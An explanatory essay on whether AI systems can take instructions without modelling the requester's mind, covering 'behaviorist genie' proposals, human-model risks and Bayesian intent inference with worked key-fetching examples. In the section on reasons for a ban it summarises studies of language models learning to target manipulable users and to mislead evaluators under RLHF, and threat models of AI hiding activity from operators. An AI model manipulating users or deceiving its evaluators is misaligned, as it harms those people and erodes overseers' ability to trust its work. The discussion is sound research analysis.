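# Can an AI be given tasks without modelling the mind of the person who asks?

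## Why an AI might be barred from modelling the person it serves

Some AI safety researchers have proposed AI systems that understand the physical world in depth but keep little or no model of human minds. Such a system might design a bridge or a drug and still be bad at deceiving people, because it would know so little about them. But it would have to take its tasks from people, who normally rely on listeners to work out what they mean. It is an open question how much of that interpretation an AI can do without.

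Suppose a person, the requester, says "hand me the red key" to a robot, and three red keys are in reach. The task specification is that sentence, together with anything else the requester supplies to single out one task. Here it is ambiguous, because it fits three possible tasks. A human helper would probably notice which door the requester is walking towards and pass the key that fits it. This takes theory of mind, the ability to attribute goals, beliefs and other mental states to someone and use them to explain or predict what they do. The example comes from *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024). The assistant in that paper infers the requester's goal and picks up the useful key, while an assistant that took the words literally might pick up either of the other two.

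Information theory measures the missing information in bits. If the candidates have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the remaining uncertainty is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, which is log₂ N for N equally likely candidates. Three equally likely keys leave log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If the table held six equally likely keys, three of them red, "hand me the key" would leave 2.58 bits and the word "red" would remove exactly one. The other 1.58 could be supplied by a longer instruction, a pointing finger, an agreed rule such as "take the nearest", a question back to the requester, or an estimate of what the requester intends. A helper who sees the requester heading for one particular door might give the matching key a probability of 0.8 and the others 0.1 each, which reduces the uncertainty to about 0.92 bits. A strict ban on modelling the requester's mind would rule out that estimate.

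### Three figures that all pass for an ambiguity rate

The frequency of ambiguous instructions can mean the share of requests that leave several candidates, the share in which the system acts on the wrong one, or the share in which it has to ask. These shares can differ widely. If three red keys are in reach, a request for the red key is ambiguous every time, whatever the robot does. A robot that grabs one at random will never ask and will be wrong two times in three. One that always asks will never be wrong, provided the requester answers clearly, but it may be very tiresome to work with.

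The same thing happens in measurements. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested software agents on the same 2,208 instructions for maintaining computer infrastructure, such as deleting an old branch of code or restarting a service. Three quarters of the instructions were deliberately vague about their target ("the old one"), so that several objects matched. The DeepSeek-v4 model, running in a program called OpenCode, acted on a wrong target in 31.8% of runs and asked a clarifying question in 1.7%. Claude Haiku 4.5, running in Claude Code, acted on a wrong target in 13.1% and asked in 44.5%. Neither is among the strongest models of late 2026, so these rates may have changed, but the example shows how poorly one of them predicts the others.

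The error rate also depends on which runs are counted. When Ji and colleagues counted only the runs in which an agent did something, they found wrong targets in 9.6% of those where the instruction named its object uniquely and 75.1% of those where the reference was vaguest.

The measured share of ambiguous requests also depends on who assembled the requests. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) tested language models on 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous, and split those 575 into 2,460 questions with a single reading each. The models often recognised the ambiguity but rarely asked about it. The 57.5% share of ambiguous questions in that collection may not match the share in what people ordinarily type.

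Liang, Zhang and Fisac (2024), in *Introspective Planning*, a study of robots that plan with language models, point out that a good planner should ask whenever the instruction is ambiguous, so a low rate of asking can mislead. They count needless questions as a share of the unambiguous tasks, and confident mistakes as a share of the cases in which the planner was certain. A question can also offer the wrong options. For example, a robot told to bring "the soda" might ask whether to bring a Coke, a Sprite or an apple, even though an apple is not a soda.

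### The proposals

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first AI alignment researchers, called one version of the idea a "behaviorist genie". *Behaviorist genie*, an entry in the AI alignment wiki Arbital, defines it as an AI kept from modelling minds in more detail than some permitted class of models allows. "Genie" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's word for an AI that carries out orders of limited scope, as opposed to a "sovereign" that pursues long-term goals on its own. "Behaviorist" alludes to the psychologists of B. F. Skinner's school, who avoided discussing what goes on inside the head.

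That limits how detailed the AI's model of a person can be, and the limit could be fairly high. The entry considers an exception for the programmers that would let the AI model some of their intentions, but not well enough to manipulate them psychologically. A behaviorist genie might therefore be allowed its three probabilities for three red keys. A mind-blind system is more restricted, because it keeps no estimate of the requester's goals or beliefs while it runs.

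The cap would be hard to enforce in either of the two designs Arbital sketches. In the first, the AI detects when a modelling problem is about to become a problem about minds and diverts it to the permitted models. It would have to notice every such case reliably, including models of things that people have merely influenced. In the second, developers use known algorithms to build an AI that does not improve itself, and human monitors approve each new subject it takes up. If the AI took up a new human-related subject every second, the monitors would have to check each one by hand.

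Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant made a fuller case in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), which covers a wider range of systems than Yudkowsky's argument. By "human models" they mean models grounded in what people say they want, do or approve of, as well as models that imitate human thinking for other purposes. An AI trained on people's approval counts as using human models, even if it keeps no estimate of what its present user wants. Kumar and Garrabrant wanted more practical work on systems that do without human models, an area they considered neglected, but they did not call for abandoning human models altogether.

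### The reasons, one by one

Manipulation is the most intuitive worry. An AI that has gone wrong might hide its activity, break into systems its operators think are secure, or persuade the operators to go along with it. A good psychological model would make all of this easier, because the AI could use it to infer which mistakes people make and which loopholes they overlook. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that, in design terms, a system with accurate models of people is a short step from one that uses those models to manipulate them.

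*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) offers some experimental support for such a restriction. It describes language models trained on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. A system with no representation of its user could not tell users apart in this way. But the training also rewarded the models for pleasing users, and without that incentive the ability to tell them apart might have stayed harmless.

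Kumar and Garrabrant put most weight on the loss of independent checks. They imagine an AI that designs a mass transit system for a new city. The AI's designers test it on invented cities and find its plans sensible and well argued. How much this should reassure them depends on how easily a bad plan could have looked good.

Suppose, for illustration, that half of the AI's plans are good and reviewers approve 90% of the good ones. If the AI knows about transit and nothing about reviewers, perhaps 10% of the bad plans also get through, and an approved plan is good with probability 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05), or 90%. If what reviewers like has shaped the AI's search for plans, perhaps 60% of the bad plans get through, and the probability falls to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.30), or 60%. The reviewers are as careful as before, but their approval is much weaker evidence that a plan is good. Kumar and Garrabrant compare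 this with a student who studies past tests instead of the material, whose scores rise but become a worse measure of what the student knows.

Banning human models would not remove the problem entirely. Developers who reject strange-looking designs and debug the AI until the strangeness disappears are also selecting for designs that get past them. Kumar and Garrabrant admit this, but expect the pressure to be weaker because it acts once per round of debugging and not throughout the AI's own search.

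*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) comes close to testing the argument. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. The study compared an imperfect reward of this kind with an accurate one, based on checking answers against a key and running programs against tests. Under the imperfect reward, models learned to persuade evaluators even when the answers were wrong. Under the accurate reward, correctness rose, human approval rose only slightly or fell, and evaluators' mistaken approvals increased much less than under the imperfect reward. On programming tasks, evaluators' confidence also became a better guide to whether the program worked.

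This supports the concern about checks, but it supports a ban less strongly. Language models learn from human writing whichever reward they are later trained on, so the comparison changed the models' training goal without removing their knowledge of people. Where correctness can be tested automatically, using that test may recover much of the independence that Kumar and Garrabrant want, but a transit plan has no such test.

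Their next reason concerns bugs. If developers narrowly fail to aim an AI at human values, an AI that acts wrongly on detailed information about what people care about could do worse than one without that information. Their toy case is a flipped sign, which makes an AI pursue the opposite of its objective. This would be a nuisance if the objective were solving puzzles, but could bring about the very worst outcomes if it were satisfying human preferences. They add that an AI which cares about human values gives other actors something to threaten. No experiment tests this argument. It applies to powerful systems that end up optimising without limit, and has little force against a robot that keeps a short list of which key someone might want.

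Finally, a sufficiently detailed model of a person might be sentient and suffer while the AI runs it and then deletes it. Bostrom calls mistreating such beings "mind crime". Arbital suggests that, to prevent it, designers might need a "nonperson predicate", a test without loopholes that certifies that a computation is not a person. This is a reason to limit how detailed a model of a mind may get. Three probabilities that add up to one could not plausibly suffer, and neither could most of what a robot would need to choose a key. Kumar and Garrabrant mention a related risk, that predicting goal-directed people could produce goal-directed subsystems inside the AI, but they think human modelling raises that risk only a little.

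Arbital's list of dangers also includes an AI that improves itself recursively and one that models distant hostile superintelligences, but these have little to do with the person making the request.

### What a ban would cost

Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that the main difficulty with avoiding human models is making the AI useful, because human preferences are the obvious source of information about what is worth doing. Without that information, humans have to turn each useful task into a well-specified problem that makes no reference to people, either on their own or with help from a system that does not model humans. This is feasible for some problems. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's structure from its amino-acid sequence, does not have to infer which task its user has in mind because it performs only one. But if an AI solved theorem proving or precise manufacturing,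 people would still have to work out how to use the solution to make the future better.

Explicit specifications are also fragile because they tend to leave out things people care about. Nobody has a clear way to automate turning a vague wish into a correct specification without modelling the person who has the wish. A later objection is that a useful system needs far more information about human wishes than the 1.58 bits at stake in the keys example. Tasks also contain information about humans anyway. A transit system is for people to ride, and even an abstract puzzle carries traces of its designer. For some jobs, imitating human thinking may be the best way to perform well. Kumar and Garrabrant do not consider their arguments decisive.

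A ban would also remove some human oversight. Overseers reveal fairly little about themselves when they reward only results, such as a valid proof or a working circuit, but a great deal when they also judge how an AI reasons. Nobody has a standard of good reasoning that is free of human judgement, so the AI will learn what its overseers accept. Keeping human models out therefore means giving up much of the feedback on reasoning, and an AI left to develop its own methods may develop ones that nobody can follow.

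Defenders of the ban can answer that it makes another kind of oversight easier, the inspection of an AI's internal workings. Inspectors might be able to tell whether an AI is thinking about physics or about people, even if they could not tell whether it is modelling people to help them or to manipulate them. Whether this benefit outweighs the objection depends on how good the inspection tools become. The ban may also offer less protection as AIs become more capable, because an AI with goals in the outside world has reason to learn about the people who control that world.

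Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, doubted the proposal for other reasons. In comments on Arbital, Christiano wrote that it would be "shocking" for developers to accept such a large loss of effectiveness for the sake of safety. Christiano also expected the proposal to add little safety, arguing that if an AI is under control only until it starts thinking about people, something is deeply wrong with it and it will probably cause trouble some other way.

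Christiano and Yudkowsky continued the argument in comments on Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*. Christiano described a "pseudo-genie", built from any genie that consults its user. Most times the original would ask a question, the pseudo-genie predicts the user's answer and acts on it. In the keys example, the original asks "which one?" every time, while the pseudo-genie asks only now and then. Christiano thought the original's only advantage was that it made no errors in predicting people, and that it required human involvement in every medium-term or long-term decision, which would soon become impractical. He also doubted that an AI could carry out instructions without being able to predict its user about as well as the pseudo-genie does.

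Yudkowsky disagreed. An AI told to make a burrito, for example, could try to avoid needless side effects and report any large ones it expects, so that the user can check them. It would not have to predict what people would think of AI burrito-making in the long run. Yudkowsky thought such an AI would plausibly be much easier to build than one that predicts people fully and correctly, though still not easy. A robot that avoids side effects would do little damage by handing over the wrong red key, but it would still have to work out which of the three keys the user wants.

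## What counts as modelling the requester's mind

A robot asked for "the red key" when there are three keys might follow a rule that the phrase means the nearest red one, which takes no psychology. It might also consider which door the requester wants to open, where they think the key is, and how they expected the robot to interpret the request. Whether a mind-blind system can do the job depends partly on which of these considerations count as modelling a mind.

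Psychologists who study infants and animals face the same problem. Zawidzki (2013), in *Commentary on Butterfill and Apperly*, complained that most of them wrongly assumed a creature must either represent other minds in full or merely generalise about behaviour. The commentary discusses *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind* (Butterfill and Apperly, 2013), which describes several abilities in between.

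### Five grades

The table sorts the possibilities for a machine into five grades. In it, u is the requester's signal, a is what the system has seen them do, s is the state of the world, g is their goal and b is their beliefs.

| Grade | What the system works out | Formal mark |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Lookup | What the signal conventionally means | task = L(u, s), where people fix the rule L in advance |
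| 2. Behaviour prediction | What the requester will do next | P(next action, given a and s), with no variable for a mental state |
| 3. Goal inference | What the requester is trying to bring about | P(g, given u, a and s) |
| 4. Belief inference | What the requester wants and takes to be true | P(g and b, given u, a and s) |
| 5. Recursive inference | What the requester expects the system to infer | P(g, given u), where the requester chose u by forecasting how the system would read it |

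Lookup needs only a table or a grammar. For "the red key", L returns every red key in reach, or a single key if people have also agreed that the robot should take the nearest. Where the requester looks or walks doesn't change the result unless the convention also gives those movements a meaning, as it might for pointing.

Behaviour prediction can look very much like mindreading. Suppose a robot has watched someone walk to the left-hand door 100 times and use key A on 80 of them. It gives key A a probability of 0.8 and hands it over, as a helper who understood what the person wanted might do. If a locksmith then swaps the locks on the left and right doors, the robot will keep favouring key A until it has seen enough new cases. But a system that infers that the person wants to get through the left-hand door, and knows which key now fits it, can switch at once.

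A goal variable also reduces the number of rules a robot needs. If a robot can pick up four cues (what the requester says, where they look, which way they walk and what they reach for) and can help in five ways, linking every cue to every kind of help takes 20 rules. Using the cues to estimate the goal, and the estimate to choose the help, takes only nine, four for the cues and five for the kinds of help. Psychologists call this kind of hidden quantity an intervening variable.

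Belief inference matters when the requester is wrong about something. Suppose they left the red key in a drawer and a colleague has since hung it on a hook. The requester walks to the drawer. A robot that infers goals but assumes everyone knows what it knows will conclude that they want something else from the drawer. If it also tracks beliefs, it can conclude that they want the key and fetch it from the hook. Psychology's classic false-belief test has the same form. *Mindreading as asynchronous coordination* (Apperly, Devine and Butterfill, 2026) uses it as an example. A boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a blue cupboard, and his mother moves it to a green one while he is out. Most people over the age of four or five expect Maxi to look in the blue cupboard.

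Recursive inference adds the requester's model of the system. For example, a requester might want one of two red keys, only one of which has a brass tag, and be able to say either "the red key" or "the tagged key". Taken literally, "the red key" fits both, but someone who wanted the tagged one could have said so. If requesters choose each phrase in proportion to how likely a literal listener is to pick the right key, a person who wants the tagged key will say "the red key" only a third of the time, while a person who wants the plain one will always say it. If both keys were equally likely initially, hearing "the red key" raises the probability of the plain one to 1/(1 + 1/3), or 75%. This inference, called pragmatic interpretation, works only if the requester considers how the listener will understand them.

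### Where theory of mind begins

Butterfill and Apperly describe a strict and a loose use of the term "theory of mind". In the strict sense, it requires representing representations, so the robot would have to represent the requester as having a possibly false thought about the key. In the loose sense, it requires only an intervening variable that plays some of the roles of a mental state. Recursive inference qualifies in both senses, while lookup and behaviour prediction qualify in neither.

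Goal inference is harder to classify. Butterfill and Apperly define a goal as an outcome that bodily movements have the function of producing, much as a heart has the function of pumping blood. In the simplest version, movements of that type have produced the outcome before and happen now partly for that reason. An observer can attribute such a goal without attributing any thoughts, so doing so is not theory of mind on the strict reading, and Butterfill and Apperly do not count it on the loose one either. But a robot's estimate of what its requester wants usually does more than label a movement. The robot keeps the estimate while the person stands still and uses it to predict movements they have not begun. In both respects the estimate resembles an attribution of desire, so it seems fair to count goal inference as theory of mind on the loose reading.

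Belief inference may or may not count as modelling a mind under the strict criterion, because a system can track beliefs without representing them as beliefs. Butterfill and Apperly show how with a simpler relation they call registration. A person registers an object at the place where they last encountered it, roughly where they last had it in view. The registration is correct if the object is still there. An observer who assumes that people act as if objects were where they register them can predict what someone with a false belief will do.

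A household robot could do this with a list of where the requester last saw each object. The list would solve the problem of the key on the hook. It would count as theory of mind on the loose reading but not the strict one, since its entries can be wrong about the world and still predict what the person does. One limit is that it could not handle a requester who believes in a fourth key that never existed, because a registration always concerns a real object. A program that assigns the requester their own probability distribution over possible states of the world comes much closer to representing beliefs as such.

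Good performance does not show which grade a creature or machine has reached. In an experiment by Hare, Call and Tomasello that Butterfill and Apperly discuss, a low-ranking chimpanzee and a dominant one both saw where food was hidden, and then only the low-ranking one saw it moved. The low-ranking chimpanzee went for the food more often than it did when the dominant one had also seen the move. It might have understood what the dominant chimpanzee knew, or it might have tracked only the other's registrations. Some researchers explain results like this with rules about behaviour alone. Butterfill and Apperly offer registration as a possibility worth testing and do not claim that chimpanzees use it.

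### A working definition

A mind-blind system can be defined as one that stays at grades 1 and 2 (lookup and behaviour prediction) while it runs. It may use the conventional meanings of words and predict what its requester will do, but it keeps no quantity, labelled or unlabelled, that functions as an estimate of what the requester wants or believes.

The line could be drawn elsewhere. Under the strict reading, an assistant could constantly infer people's goals and still count as not modelling their minds, which would make it too easy to show that an AI can take instructions without modelling the requester's mind. If predicting behaviour also counted as modelling minds, even a lift that has learned to wait on the ground floor at half past eight would qualify.

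The definition concerns how a system works, so it does not exclude every system that benefits from facts about minds. Butterfill and Apperly separate theory of mind *abilities* from theory of mind *cognition*. They imagine a thief, Hannah, who steals only when nobody's eyes are in view. She avoids being caught because people whose eyes she cannot see usually cannot see her. She exploits a fact about what others perceive without needing to represent anyone as perceiving anything. A mind-blind system may have abilities like Hannah's.

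The philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" is a theory of what it takes for the requester to have a goal, so it doesn't undermine this distinction. As Street (2024) explains in *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment*, Dennett holds that ascribing beliefs, intentions and desires to a system is justified to the extent that it helps us explain and predict what the system does. Apperly and colleagues add that, on this view, the ascriptions are an interpretation of behaviour and carry no commitment about what goes on in the head. A machine that predicts its requester well enough might therefore seem to know all there is to know about the requester's mind. But Dennett's theory doesn't settle whether the machine uses goals to make its predictions, which changing the locks is one way to test.

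The definition does not require accuracy, so a robot that is confidently wrong about what its requester wants is still modelling them. Apperly and colleagues argue that accuracy cannot be the whole standard even for people. No finite set of observations can show that Maxi thinks his chocolate is in the blue cupboard, rather than that it is there every day except Thursdays. People are also inconsistent, so an observer has to decide which of their choices reflect their preferences and which were mistakes. Apperly and colleagues conclude that successful mindreading means arriving at mental states that other people, including the person in question, would accept as plausible and appropriate. This relies on many shared background assumptions. A machine needs such assumptions too, and its designers can build many of them in before it meets anyone.

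### Models made in advance, and models nobody wrote down

Apperly and colleagues divide mindreading into three steps. Rules first exclude most possibilities, such as Anna Karenina having an opinion about smartphones. Then a few plausible candidates come to mind, and the mindreader picks the most appropriate. Designers can do the first two steps for a machine and leave the last to the requester. In Street's example, a user types "Help me file my tax return" and may want to find an adviser, complete a return or learn how filing works. Psychologists could discover these three wishes through interviews and put them on a menu, and the program would then do whatever the user selects.

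The psychologists' knowledge is a design-time model. It shaped the program, but the program does not update it in response to the person at the keyboard. A run-time model is an estimate of the requester that the system forms or revises while it works. The definition rules out only run-time models. Programs that infer beliefs and desires also depend heavily on design-time knowledge. Apperly and colleagues note that such programs have matched human judgements impressively, but only in toy worlds with a small range of possible beliefs and desires.

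A design-time model may also suit some requesters better than others. In an experiment that Apperly and colleagues describe, adults aged 18 to 25 chose the best interpretation of a picture of a father and daughter, with twenty people in each condition. Without any context, 60% said that the father was focused on what his daughter was saying and 20% that he was worried about news he had to give her. When the researchers added that he had invited her out to tell her about his decision to divorce her mother, the figures became 20% and 80%. In a further study, older adults most often thought that he was annoyed with her. In another project, 2,612 adolescents and adults interpreted a story more successfully when they resembled its author, although the best mindreaders depended least on this resemblance. If designers are like other people in this respect, their menus will work best for users who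 resemble them, and a mind-blind program will not detect when a user does not.

Machine learning makes the boundary between design-time and run-time models less clear. A trained network's general knowledge of people is a design-time model if training ends before release. If the network uses that knowledge to work out what the current user wants, the result is a run-time model. Kumar and Garrabrant's term "human models" includes both, so their worry about independent checks can apply even to a mind-blind system such as the tax program.

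The other distinction is between explicit and implicit models. Engineers can read an explicit model directly, for example as a list of three keys with a probability beside each. An implicit model carries the same information in a form that nobody wrote down or labelled, such as the activity of many units in a neural network.

People also seem to have implicit models. Butterfill and Apperly cite an experiment in which adults had to say where a ball was while an onlooker was present. The adults answered more slowly when the onlooker had a false belief about the ball, even though that belief was irrelevant to the task. Psychologists disagree about what such results mean. According to Cognition and Culture's *Why reading minds is not like reading words*, Cecilia Heyes holds that implicit mindreading comes from purely associative processes, which she calls "submentalizing", and is not mindreading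 at all. Her co-author Frith attributes it to an early-developing system dedicated to reading minds.

The same disagreement could arise over a neural network, and calling its model "implicit" would not resolve it. Inspectors would have to look for an intervening variable, an internal quantity that responds in the same way to different signs of the same goal, such as a glance at a door and a question about its lock. They could then alter that quantity and see whether the system's choices change as they would if the requester's goal had changed. If so, the system has a goal model even though nobody programmed one. If the inspectors find only separate associations between cues and responses, the system is predicting behaviour without a goal model. Researchers have found models of the user inside language models, so a ban on explicit models alone would miss some important cases.

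### Hard cases

A vending machine is the easiest case of something that has a task but no model of the requester's mind. When a customer presses B4, the machine releases a packet of crisps, but nothing in it could be true or false of the customer. Even if we described it as assigning a probability of 1 to the customer's wanting crisps, nothing else the customer did could change this supposed estimate. If they press B4 while pointing at the chocolate in C2, the machine still releases crisps.

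A robot that replays recorded movements is mind-blind for the same reason. An engineer guides its arm once, and the robot stores the joint angles and repeats them when someone presses a button. If someone moves the lock ten centimetres, the robot will push the key into the door frame. A robot could correct its aim if it had worked out that the engineer was trying to get the key into the lock, but it would then have inferred a goal. This is true even of a "literal" robot, which assumes that the engineer was just opening the door, without meaning to teach.

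The tax program is mind-blind as long as it shows everyone the same menu. It is still mind-blind if it moves an option to the top because people who arrive from a certain page usually click on it, which is behaviour prediction. It begins goal inference, perhaps without the user noticing any difference, when it combines the user's wording, hesitations and earlier visits into an estimate of what they are trying to achieve, and uses that estimate to order the menu, write the help text and decide when to interrupt.

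Determining whether a text predictor models the requester's mind requires looking at how it works inside, as well as what it was built to predict. A phone keyboard that suggests "morning" after "good", because the two words often occur together, only predicts behaviour. A large language model also learns by predicting the next piece of text, but it may come to represent a writer's aims because they help it predict what the writer will write next.

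The most awkward case for the definition is a program that raises money for charity. One donor believes that a red light blinking before nine in the morning is God telling him he has not given enough. The program's only information about him is that his donations have been 20% higher on days when he saw such a light. It has no variable for any belief, so it is mind-blind under the definition. Yet if its task is to maximise donations and it controls a red light, it can manipulate him.

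The donor's reasons matter when circumstances change. If a neighbour tells him that the light comes from a faulty smoke alarm, a system that represents his belief can predict that the effect will disappear, while the program will keep predicting an extra 20% until its records reflect the change. The program also could not predict how he would explain his generosity. A system that could predict such explanations across many new situations would probably need something that functions as a belief, so calling it mind-blind would be misleading.

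### The objection that every concept is already human

A reader who commented on *Thoughts on Human Models* doubted that any useful system could avoid modelling people, at least implicitly, arguing that practically any useful set of concepts is implicitly human. The reader thought only quantum field theory might be free of human influence, and perhaps not even that. Even a measure of an AI's side effects, which may seem unrelated to people, has to separate important differences between a room's physical states from unimportant ones, and designers tend to do this according to what people value. For example, a broken vase counts as a side effect, but a slightly different arrangement of air molecules does not.

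The same objection applies to the keys. A piece of metal is a key because of what people do with it, so a robot that can tell keys from other pieces of metal has already learned something about human purposes. Another commenter added that people are bad at noticing their own assumptions, so developers who believed they had removed every trace of humanity from their data, algorithms and hardware would probably be wrong.

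If every concept shaped by human interests counts as a human model, this objection succeeds, and no practical system is mind-blind. The definition avoids that result because it requires less of a mind-blind system. The concept of a key, for example, reflects what people in general do with keys and is the same whoever is asking. It is a design-time model and contains no estimate of which door this requester wants to open.

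Someone defending the proposal in the same discussion replied that it aims to avoid particular hazards, not to achieve independence from humans for its own sake. A definition of "human-independent" that allows only fundamental physics is the wrong one, and the remedy is to return to the concrete reasons for wanting a definition. Arbital similarly treats preventing mind crime and preventing the manipulation of programmers as different goals that partly overlap. Knowing what keys are hardly helps a robot manipulate anyone, and its concept of a key cannot suffer.

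The first reader accepted that the hazards matter but expected the tension to remain. Fundamental physics could still serve as a benchmark, because comparing a system with it would show where human values had entered the design. The reader also warned that the amount of human modelling and the share of it that is implicit can vary separately, so pressure to reduce the total might produce systems that model people less but mostly in ways that are hard to understand. This is a good reason for the definition to cover implicit models, although covering them makes compliance much harder to check.

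The reply about hazards also shows that the definition does not rule out manipulation. The definition separates predicting behaviour from inferring goals because a system starts to interpret what its requester wants when it infers goals. But manipulation can begin with predicting behaviour, which the definition permits, as in the cases of the donor and the red light. To prevent it, developers would also have to restrict which human behaviour a system may predict, or what it may do with its predictions.

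## Intent inference: how it works and why it may be necessary

A mind-blind robot may predict where its requester will walk, but it may not estimate which door they want to open. Robots and software assistants that do estimate goals often use Bayesian inference. They list goals the requester might have, calculate how likely the requester's words and actions would be under each one, and favour the goals that best explain what the requester said and did. Researchers call this inverse planning because it works back from actions to a goal, while an ordinary planner works from a goal to actions.

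### Three keys and one step to the left

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a goal as

P(g | u, a, s) = P(g | s) × P(a | g, s) × P(u | g, s) ÷ Z

Here g is a possible goal, u the requester's words, a their actions and s the state of the world. P(g | s) is the prior, the goal's probability before the robot has seen or heard anything from the requester. The next two terms are the probabilities that someone with that goal would act this way and say this. Dividing by Z, the sum of the product of these three terms over all the goals, makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula assumes that once the goal is fixed, the person's actions reveal nothing more about their words. This is a simplification, since someone with full hands may both walk differently and ask for more.

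To fill in P(a | g, s), the robot needs a theory of how people act. If it assumed that they always take the cheapest route, a single detour would reduce the probability of their real goal to zero. Many systems therefore use the softmax, or Boltzmann, model of a roughly rational person:

P(a | g, s) = exp(−β C(a, g)) ÷ Σ exp(−β C(a′, g))

C(a, g) is the total cost of reaching goal g when the person begins with action a, and the sum covers every action a′ they could have taken. The number β measures how rational they are. At β = 0 they act at random, and as β grows they more reliably choose the action with the lowest total cost.

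The numbers in this example are invented. Three red keys fit three doors, on the left, in the middle and on the right. The requester takes one step to the left and says "hand me the red key". Reaching the left door takes 4 units of effort if their first step is to the left, 5 if it is straight ahead and 6 if it is to the right. For the right door, these figures are reversed. The middle door takes 4 units if the first step is straight ahead and 5 if it is to either side. With β = 1, someone who wants the left door steps left with probability e⁻⁴/(e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁵ + e⁻⁶), or 0.665. The key to the middle door also has a brass tag, which someone who wanted that key would mention half the time.

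| Door wanted | Prior | Probability of the step | Probability of the words | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.333 | 0.665 | 1.0 | 0.772 |
| Middle | 0.333 | 0.212 | 0.5 | 0.123 |
| Right | 0.333 | 0.090 | 1.0 | 0.105 |

One step and one sentence have raised the probability of the left door from a third to 0.77 and reduced the uncertainty from 1.58 bits to 1.00. But this probability depends heavily on β, which the robot cannot observe. If β were 3, the probability would be 0.97. If β were 0, the step would provide no information, and the missing brass tag alone would put the probability at 0.4. A robot that overestimates people's efficiency will therefore infer too much when somebody merely steps around a chair.

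The psychology here assumes only that the requester has a goal, dislikes effort and makes mistakes. Even so, a mind-blind system is not allowed to keep the three probabilities in the last column.

### How CLIPS works

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who supplied the example of the three red keys, built a fuller version of this method called CLIPS, for "cooperative language-guided inverse plan search". They tested it mainly in a gridworld, a puzzle on a board of squares, where a human player wants one of four coloured gems, often behind locked doors. Each key opens one door of its own colour and then disappears. The robot cannot collect gems, but it can fetch keys, hand them over and unlock doors.

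CLIPS first assumes that the human has a joint plan covering both players. For each gem, a planner works out how the human and the robot together could reach it with the least effort. The softmax formula then turns the effort required into probabilities for pairs of actions, one by the human and one by the robot. This avoids a regress in which the robot has to model the human's model of the robot, and so on, because the human in the model plans for the team and expects the robot to do its part. CLIPS also spreads its probability for β over 33 values between 1/8 and 32 instead of assuming one fixed value.

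Next comes a model of how people turn plans into requests. The imagined human looks a few steps ahead in the joint plan, keeps the actions worth mentioning (picking up a key, handing it over, unlocking a door) and puts up to three of them into a command. A language model then estimates how likely a person would be to express that command in the words the robot actually heard. It has 18 examples of commands and matching sentences to go by. Several commands could lie behind the same sentence, so CLIPS adds up their probabilities:

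P(u | π) = Σ P(u | c) × P(c | π)

where π is the joint plan and the sum covers every possible command c. This is a modest form of pragmatic interpretation. The imagined speaker says something short and useful about the plan, but does not rehearse how the robot would take each possible phrase.

CLIPS then updates its beliefs about the goal after every move, multiplying the weight of each combination of goal and plan by the probability of the human's latest action and of anything they said. It leaves the robot's own actions out of this calculation. If it treated a robot's standing still as part of the human's plan, it would conclude that the human must want a gem they can reach without help.

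Finally, the robot chooses the action with the lowest expected cost, averaged over everything the human might want. This may not be the best action for the most likely goal. Suppose that cost is measured in time, and that fetching the right key takes four minutes, fetching a wrong one takes twelve because the robot has to go back, and fetching a master key from the next room, which opens every door, takes six. If the robot has only heard the words, the left key has a 0.4 probability of being the right one and would take 8.8 minutes on average, so the robot should fetch the master key. Once it has also seen the step to the left, that average falls to about 5.8 minutes, and the robot should fetch the left key. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give a similar case in which a player asks the robot to unlock a red door when there are two, and the robot picks the door that leads to both of the gems the player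 may want.

The method also corrects incomplete instructions. In one problem, the player asks for a single red key but needs two to reach the red gem, and CLIPS fetches both. In a simulated household, someone puts three plates on a table and asks for "the forks and knives", and the robot has to work out that they want three of each. In the key problem, fetching two keys is not among the tasks that the player's words literally describe. Counting the candidates that fit a sentence, as with the 1.58 bits for the three keys, can therefore understate how much information a literal reader lacks.

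### What the test measured

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues ran CLIPS on 30 gridworld problems and on 25 in VirtualHome, a household simulator, where the person might be setting a table, preparing food or choosing drinks. They compared it with versions that inferred the goal from words alone or from actions alone, and with two literal readers, which used a language model to turn the person's words into a command and then carried it out. If several objects fitted the command, one reader chose at random and the other chose the object that made the command easiest to carry out. The two performed equally well on the household problems, so those have one literal score. A hundred people also judged 15 gridworld problems each.

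Precision is the share of the robot's help that was right, and recall is the share of the right help that it gave.

| | Gridworld precision | Gridworld recall | Household precision | Household recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Goal inferred from words only | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.96 |
| Goal inferred from actions only | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| Literal reader, cheapest match | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
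| Literal reader, random match | 0.58 | 0.47 | – | – |
| Human raters | 0.83 | 0.85 | – | – |

With the better literal reader, plans were 55% longer than with CLIPS in the gridworld and 48% longer in the household. CLIPS also beat the average human rater at choosing the right help, perhaps because the right help was defined as the most efficient, which a planner can compute but a person has to estimate by eye. Its choices still correlated closely with the raters' average (0.96).

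In the gridworld, most of the improvement over literal reading came from treating the sentence as part of somebody's plan, which raised precision from 0.65 to 0.90. Seeing the person's actions as well added only 0.07. In the household tasks, inferring the plan from words alone gave slightly lower precision than literal reading, and the robot needed both words and actions to do well. This makes sense because "the forks and knives" doesn't reveal how many people are coming to dinner, which the robot can tell from the plates.

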